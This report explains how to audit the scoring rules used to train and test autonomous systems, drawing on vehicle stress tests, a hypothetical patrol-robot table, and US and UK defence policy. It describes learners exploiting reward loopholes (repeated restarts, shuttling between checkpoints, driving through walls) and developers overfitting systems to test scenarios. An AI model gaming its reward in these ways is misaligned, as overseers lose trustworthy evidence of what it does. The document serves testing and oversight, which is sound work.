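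Koren and colleagues traced the useless results to their definition of failure, which included any collision. This left a loophole in the search's own score, because it counted cases where a pedestrian walks into the car, which can also happen on real roads. They suggested counting only collisions that were the car's fault.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found the same problem with two cars and two pedestrians. All 25 failures the search returned involved a pedestrian approaching a car that had already stopped. The team tried two fixes in separate experiments.

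The first was a bonus for failures that differed from those already found. With the bonus, the search returned 25 failures, 15 of them caused by pedestrians. The other ten were useful, whereas the search had found no useful failures before. In four of these, the leading car braked too little, and in six, the second car followed too closely.

The other repair was a blame rule based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for how road users must respond when they get dangerously close. A collision counted only if the car had violated these formulas for more than a chosen share of the run. The car was blameless in most of the collisions found without the blame rule, but it had driven improperly in all of those found with it, usually for more than a quarter of the run.

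A blame rule can also hide failures, because the search isn't rewarded for finding a collision that the rule excuses. Corso and colleagues warn that the rule's settings, such as how hard a car must brake, affect which failures turn up. Their printed formula probably contains a mistake. In runs without a collision that counts, it deducts more points the worse the car drove, which would steer the search away from bad driving, although they say they wanted to find more of it.

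Comparing the system with a baseline is another way to discount hopeless scenarios. *Adversarial Experimentation in Atlatl* (2025), a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, tested three programs that play Atlatl, a wargame on a hexagonal grid. It scored each scenario by the difference in results between a match of Blue against Red and a match of Red against itself. If Blue's position is unwinnable, both matches should go badly for Blue's side, so the difference stays small and the search gains little from the scenario.

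The thesis generated 20,000 varied scenarios and calculated how much each setting contributed to the differences in score. A local search then reduced the programs' performance by up to 65 percent by making small changes to scenarios. The two scripted programs struggled most when the forces were unequal or the opponent changed. The third, a neural network, was more sensitive to scenario length and unfamiliar terrain. These results don't show whether Atlatl's points reward good tactics, because the search never looked for bad tactics that score well.

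### Training an optimiser on the draft score

Testers can audit the scoring rule by training a learner on it before anyone builds the real system around it. The learner is only for testing, so it doesn't have to be fit for use. Testers can give it more computing time than the real system will get, and train several versions with different methods, since one may find a loophole that another misses.

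Before training starts, experts write a separate list of violations. For the patrol robot at the fuel depot, the list might include touching a person, blocking the fire exit, restarting during a run and passing through a wall. After training, they check the best runs for violations on the list and for any it missed. The table shows what could happen with the robot if the learner always found the highest score.

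| Round | Repair made beforehand | Best run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Restarts over and over in its dock | 240 |
| 2 | Harness remembers visits after a restart | Shuttles between two checkpoints | 120 |
| 3 | A checkpoint scores again only after the other nine | Drives through a wall | 50 |
| 4 | Wall made solid | Three full laps | 30 |

Training settles on the trick that scores highest, so a single round would have found only the restart trick. Testers therefore have to fix each fault and train again until the best runs look acceptable. Any score above 30 points, the total for three legitimate laps, needs an explanation.

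Experts should keep the list of violations out of the training reward. If the learner loses points for each listed violation, it will avoid those violations and may find others that the list can't reveal. When testers turn a violation into a penalty, they need a new way to check for the behaviour the penalty is meant to prevent.

The list is most useful when compared with runs by another system. Suppose the learner blocks the fire exit in 60 of its best 100 runs, while the depot's old patrol software does so in only 5 of 100. The scoring rule doesn't mention the exit, but something about standing there evidently earns points. If both figures were 5, blocking the exit would probably have no effect on the score. That would still be a problem, because a robot that isn't penalized for blocking the exit may do so for other reasons, and a search for high scores can easily miss a hazard that doesn't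 affect the score.

### Watching the best runs

The review is slow, and the experts can learn very little from a final score. Goecks and colleagues, the US Army researchers whose simulated tanks crossed impassable ground, found visualisation tools "essential" for uncovering unintended behaviour after training. They wanted better tools to explain each detail of the software commander's actions and plans. They also recommended testing the agent periodically during training against a commander that follows fixed rules or doctrine, which gives testers an earlier chance to notice odd behaviour.

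In their planning simulator, for example, replays showed a commander that fought with its most powerful armoured units and kept vulnerable ones away from the enemy. Many other plans could have produced the same casualty figures. An officer watching the replay could judge whether this was sound tactics or a way of protecting the score, which no one can tell from the reward formula.

Reviewers can't watch every run, so they need help choosing which to watch. In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024) developed methods that could help, although they meant them for testing agents. At the research organisation MITRE, they trained agents to play CyberStrike, a strategy game they had built.

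Their program alters one item in what the agent observes at one moment, as a faulty sensor might. If the agent then acts differently enough, the program plays out the rest of the game and compares the result with the original game on "properties" that the researchers chose beforehand, such as whether the agent won or how many steps incurred a penalty. It then ranks the alterations by how much they changed each property. The computation required grows with the number of alterations and the length of the game, so the researchers simulate only a sample.

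The record of properties is the useful part for a score audit. The researchers also log these properties for unaltered games, and they don't have to be part of the agent's reward. Testers could log each item on their list of violations in the same way. The framework also draws maps that group similar situations by the agent's internal activity. Reviewers could watch one run from each group instead of a hundred runs that exploit the same loophole.

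### What the Pentagon's guidebook advises

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends three related methods. One is adversarial testing, which uses simulated enemies and hostile AI to probe for weaknesses. Testers should repeat it as they learn more about the system. Its results depend on assumptions about how an enemy would behave, and those assumptions may be wrong.

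Boundary testing looks for conditions where a small change makes a large difference to the system's behaviour. A drone might land safely in a 20-knot wind and crash in a 22-knot one, so testers would concentrate their real flights around those speeds. The method works only if the simulation represents the system well enough.

Failure-path testing follows sequences of events that could lead to an error, such as invalid commands, lost network connections or two processes acting at the same time. The guidebook advises automating these tests and repeating them after every change to the software. It warns that the tests can raise false alarms and miss real faults, and that it is hard to map every path in a complex system.

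All three look for failures in the system, so none would reveal a score that rewards the wrong thing. But testers could also apply failure-path testing to the harness. A test that sent the patrol robot contradictory commands and then checked the log would have exposed the restart trick without a learner.

### When the search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near-collision. Lee and colleagues write that either none could happen from that starting position or the search failed to find one. Plain random simulation, given the same computing time and the same 100 encounters, found no near-collisions. A tester who used only that method might have wrongly concluded that the prototype had no such failures.

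A search also can't find what its simulator leaves out. In these tests, the aircraft's sensors had no errors and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures that depend on a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignores an alert. A behaviour search has the same limit, and can't reveal that a learner would block the depot's fire exit if the simulator doesn't include one.

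Testers also can't estimate a failure rate from a guided search that finds no failures, because the search chooses its runs deliberately and they aren't a fair sample. Random runs from a realistic model are a fair sample of what the model predicts, so a long series without failures gives some evidence of how rare failures are. Mathematical proof can rule out failures completely, but only within a model of the system. Lee and colleagues note that such proofs are hard to apply to large, complex systems, so engineers often simplify the model or prove only part of it.

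Testers can measure how good their search is by planting loopholes. Suppose they add ten faults to copies of the patrol robot's score and harness, and the learner finds four. It would be unwise to trust it when it finds nothing wrong with the original. If it finds all ten, a clean result is more reassuring, provided the planted faults were as hard to find as real ones. That is difficult to arrange, because people can plant only the kinds of loophole they have already thought of.

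## What counts as a pass, and how much testing supports it?

The simplest pass criterion is a threshold on the average score, such as the 24 points over 100 runs that the fuel depot's owner asked of the patrol robot, but an average can hide a rare disaster.

Suppose one system scores 100 in 99 runs but kills somebody in the hundredth, which scores 0, so its average is 99. Another system scores 98 every time and never hurts anyone. A pass mark of 98.5 would accept the first system and reject the second. A shorter test would probably make the first one look better still. If each run has a 1 percent chance of a death, a 20-run test has an 82 percent chance of including none, and the system would then average 100.

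The buyer could score a fatal run lower, but the score would have to be below −100 to put the safe system ahead, or below −1,900 if only one run in 1,000 were fatal. It is simpler to make deaths a gate, so that a single death fails the system.

Even a sensible threshold needs a margin for chance variation in the scores. If the patrol robot's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 1 point. A robot whose true average is 23 then passes the 24-point test about one time in six. To limit the chance of accepting a robot whose true average is below 24 to about 5 percent, the owner has to require an average of roughly 25.6 over the 100 runs.

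Too many gates can make a good system fail. If a test has ten gates and a good system trips each by accident 1 percent of the time, the system fails about one test in ten. Gates therefore suit harms that nobody would accept in exchange for points, and they work badly for minor faults such as a single jolt in a drive.

### Three criteria in order

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has three criteria, which its designers ranked in a fixed order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision is the system's purpose, but it ranks last. Tucker Hamilton worked on the system before he gave his talk about the drone and its operator.

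The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It keeps calculating what would happen if it rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up hard. Just before it would be too late for that manoeuvre to work, the system takes control, flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. This is a form of run-time assurance, with a human pilot in place of the untrusted software.

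"Do no harm" means that the system must not cause an accident, for instance by acting on bad terrain data. "Do not impede" matters because fighter pilots fly low on purpose. They would switch off a system that kept interrupting their attack runs, and it would then prevent no collisions. So the system waits longer to act than a competent pilot normally would.

Read as a strict priority, this ranking favours a system that never acts, much as it favoured the drone that stayed on the ground. Testers need a pass mark for each of the first two aims, and can then choose the design that does best on the third. Here are three invented designs, each tested on 1,000 low-level flights and 1,000 dives at the ground:

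| Design | Accidents it causes | Unwanted interventions in low flight | Collisions avoided in dives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acts late | 0 | 1 | 970 |
| Acts early | 0 | 60 | 999 |

The first design ranks highest under strict priority, and the third ranks highest if only avoided collisions count. If a design must have no accidents and at most two unwanted interventions to pass, the second is the best, although it lets 30 aircraft hit the ground. Whether it is the right choice depends on how many pilots would switch off the third design.

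Pilots tested both sides of this trade-off in real flights at Edwards Air Force Base. They dived at the ground to see whether the system recovered the aircraft, and flew low to see whether it interfered with their flying. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014, and it has since saved more than ten pilots. In one case in 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system began to pull his aircraft out of the dive that followed.

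Counting a save assumes that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That assumption is stronger when the pilot was unconscious than when the pilot might have pulled up a moment later. A count of saves also measures only the third aim. The useful figures for the other two are harmful and unwanted recoveries per hour flown.

### As good as a person, one task at a time

A pass mark can also be based on the standards that trained human operators have to meet. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems suggests this approach, but warns that such standards may not exist, may not fit a new capability, and may need an expert to interpret them.

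Tests for people leave a lot out, so a robot that meets the human standard has met only the written part of it. A new guard at the depot might pass probation by patrolling properly for a week. Nobody checks whether the guard would block the fire exit for two hours, because people know not to. The guidebook makes a related point about military operating concepts, which leave many assumptions unstated because their writers rely on humans to infer them.

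The comparison also has to bind both sides to the same rules, unlike AlphaDogfight's match between Heron's program and an Air Force pilot.

Task-based certification is more promising. The guidebook describes it as a shift from checking individual requirements to testing whether a system can perform the tasks needed for its mission. Testers can certify a system for a few tasks and add others as it matures, much as people gain qualifications. They can also withhold certification for any task on which the system hasn't proved trustworthy.

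Porter and colleagues had proposed something similar for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. They compare such a system to a medical resident. The system trains on all its skills, but at first testers certify only the least risky one, for use under supervision. While it works, it records what it would have done with its riskier skills. As that record improves, the system gets more dangerous work and less supervision.

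The depot's owner could first certify the robot to work only at night, when the depot is empty. During the day, a human would drive it while it logs what it would have done around people. As in the open-loop driving tests, the robot never carries out its own decisions, so the log can give good evidence that it isn't ready to work around people but weaker evidence that it is.

Certifying a system for each task separately doesn't certify it for the whole mission. If a mission needs four tasks in a row and each fails 1 percent of the time, the mission fails almost 4 percent of the time, assuming the tasks don't interfere with one another. But according to the guidebook, some unintended effects appear only when components and systems operate together.

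### The arithmetic of clean runs

A gate such as "no contact with a person" raises the question of how many clean runs are enough. If a system fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs enough runs that a system with a 1 percent failure rate would get through all of them at most 5 percent of the time:

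0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 clean runs. For small failure rates, a good approximation is 3 divided by the rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at two hours a run, without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 days |
| 1% | 299 | 25 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 6.8 years |

The last row shows how much testing can be needed when the standard is human performance. If guards walk into a colleague once in 10,000 patrols, it takes about 30,000 clean runs to show that the robot is no worse. A fast simulator may complete that many in a night, but doing so with a real robot is impractical.

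The 95 percent describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular robot is safe enough. That probability also depends on how likely the robot was to be safe enough before the test.

The rule also often fails good systems. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs has a tenth of the 1 percent failure limit, yet it has only a 74 percent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer. With 628 runs and at most two failures allowed, a system that fails 1 percent of the time still passes only about 5 percent of the time, while the good system passes 97 percent of the time. Owners will probably be more willing to allow a few missed checkpoints than a few injured guards.

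The tester has to set the number of runs and the number of permitted failures before the test begins. Suppose a developer whose robot fails 1 percent of the time may start a new series of 299 runs after each series that contains a failure. Within ten series, the robot has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once, even if nobody improves it.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the test runs are a random sample of real working conditions. If testers can draw such a sample, 299 runs are enough, regardless of how many different situations the system could meet, which the guidebook puts at billions to trillions.

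Usually nobody can ensure that test scenarios match the mix of conditions a robot will meet in use. Suppose the robot is safe in clear weather but hits somebody in 10 percent of foggy runs. Fog covers a fifth of the depot's nights but appears in only 1 percent of the test scenarios. The robot then fails in one test run out of 1,000 and has a 74 percent chance of passing, but it fails 2 percent of the time on real nights, twice the 1 percent limit. The problem is worse for a weapon, because an enemy who learns about this weakness will wait for fog.

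The runs must also be independent. If the simulator has no randomness, running one scenario 299 times gives the same evidence as running it once. Runs spread across ten maps give more evidence, but still little about how the system would perform on a new map.

Some good testing practice conflicts with the formula too. The guidebook recommends running large batches of cheap simulations, then a few accurate tests that concentrate on the most informative conditions and skip those where the system is sure to fail or easily succeed. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the selected tests are no longer a random sample. Even if chosen at random, twenty clean runs with a real robot would rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent. The rest of the confidence comes from the simulator and depends on how well it matches reality. When the two kinds of test disagree, the guidebook advises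 finding the flaw in the model and repeating the large batch.

Developers may be tempted to tune a system on the test scenarios, which makes the test a poor measure of reliability. If a robot fails in 2 percent of scenarios, 299 runs will expose about six failures. The developers can write a special case for each one and run the same 299 scenarios again. The robot will then pass them all, but its failure rate in the field will still be close to 2 percent. Only new scenarios would reveal this, so the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI calls for a test set that developers never see.

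After a software update, the clean runs belong to a version that may no longer be in use. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, describe a force that can change its weapons' behaviour overnight but can't test the changes that fast. They cite the Navy's 2024 update of its Aegis combat software on ships at sea, and a Defense Science Board study that found the gap between fielding and testing widening. They suggest, among other things, letting sound evidence from developmental tests count towards operational ones.

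The guidebook recommends isolating safety-critical code from the rest, so that a change to the map display doesn't require retesting the brakes. This helps only as long as the isolation holds, and it doesn't help with a system that keeps learning after delivery. The guidebook describes any test result for such a system as a snapshot, and gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid everything brown.

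Testers can pool evidence from successive versions by plotting a growth curve, which tracks failures over time and projects the trend. If three versions of the robot had 40, 20 and 10 failures per 1,000 runs, the curve might predict 5 for the fourth. But the fourth version may be the first to patrol in daylight, and according to the guidebook, most growth-curve models ignore changes in the environment. A growth curve is useful for deciding when a system is ready for its acceptance test, but it is a poor substitute for that test.

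### What the Pentagon requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. Senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive requires rigorous verification and realistic testing, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Testers must show that any AI in the weapon is robust "according to design requirements". After the first operational tests, they must check that software changes haven't weakened critical safety features. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests.

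These provisions require "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will keep avoiding unintended engagements, without setting a failure rate or a number of runs. That is understandable in a rule that covers everything from guided munitions to drone swarms, but it leaves each programme to choose its own failure rate and number of runs from the table of clean runs.

Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the directive, told Breaking Defense that it bans no particular weapon and doesn't cover science and technology work. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that carries out the strike.

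On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to revise the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version seems to be public, though officials may have issued one without announcing it. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days. Officials are to publish these only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them.

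By contrast, the guidebook states that it is not a directive, and it does not claim that its methods guarantee success. It calls for testers to join a programme while others are still writing the requirements, which has rarely happened. It also recommends collecting the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe and fit for its purpose. The argument starts from a broad claim, breaks it into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. It also lists "defeaters", reasons the claim might be false, and answers them.

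Other recent orders prioritise speed. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the Pentagon's operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its earlier size. The office still has its legal duties but has fewer people to question a programme's choice of scenarios or pass marks.

In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that it tells officials to accept test results from other services and to grant interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Reusing results avoids a lot of duplicated work and is sound when the conditions match. But results from a desert range are weak evidence about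 a harbour, and it can be hard to tell which changes are material without running the tests again.

Contests are also gaining importance. Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created that same month, is meant to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders as writing that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". Combat shows things no simulator can, but it offers few runs and no control over the conditions. A competition only ranks its entrants.

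The people who judge the results may also want the systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists one task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests. Putting testers and users together speeds up feedback but removes some of the independence that the operational test office was meant to provide.

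### Does anybody have to audit the score?

Neither the directive's testing provisions nor the June memorandum calls for an audit of the scoring rule. The guidebook is only advisory, so it can't require one. The manual on operational testing of AI doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

The guidebook comes close in advising that requirements state the "fitness criteria" for judging a system's decisions and that someone check the requirements for conflicts. It also shows how a loophole can arise, using the example of a robot arm that must avoid obstacles. Engineers might write that the arm shall not touch the objects on a certain list, but no list can include everything the arm might encounter. A score based on that requirement would not count contact with unlisted objects.

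A Pentagon instruction on software that took effect in September 2026 may do more in practice. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, AI-written code, including automated tests, must get the same or similar review as human-written code. Reviewers look for logical errors and subtle bugs, among other things. They might well catch a harness that loses its record of the robot's visits after a restart. They would have less reason to object to a rule that awards the robot points for shuttling between two checkpoints, because that code does what its author intended.

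Britain's 2024 directive on military AI, JSP 936, implements ethical principles from 2022, one of which is that AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Like "sufficient confidence" in the US directive, this principle sets an aim without specifying how to measure it. Britain, the US and more than 50 other countries have also endorsed a 2023 declaration on military AI, which says that states should develop these systems with transparent and auditable methods and design procedures. A scoring rule arguably counts as one of those procedures, but the declaration doesn't require anyone to audit it.

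The depot owner could make an assurance case, which might rest on the claim that a robot with a higher score patrols better. Paper checks and a behaviour search would be evidence for that claim. One defeater, or reason to doubt it, would be that the log has no entry for blocking the fire exit. The owner couldn't rebut this with 299 clean runs, because the log would look clean whether or not the robot had blocked the exit.
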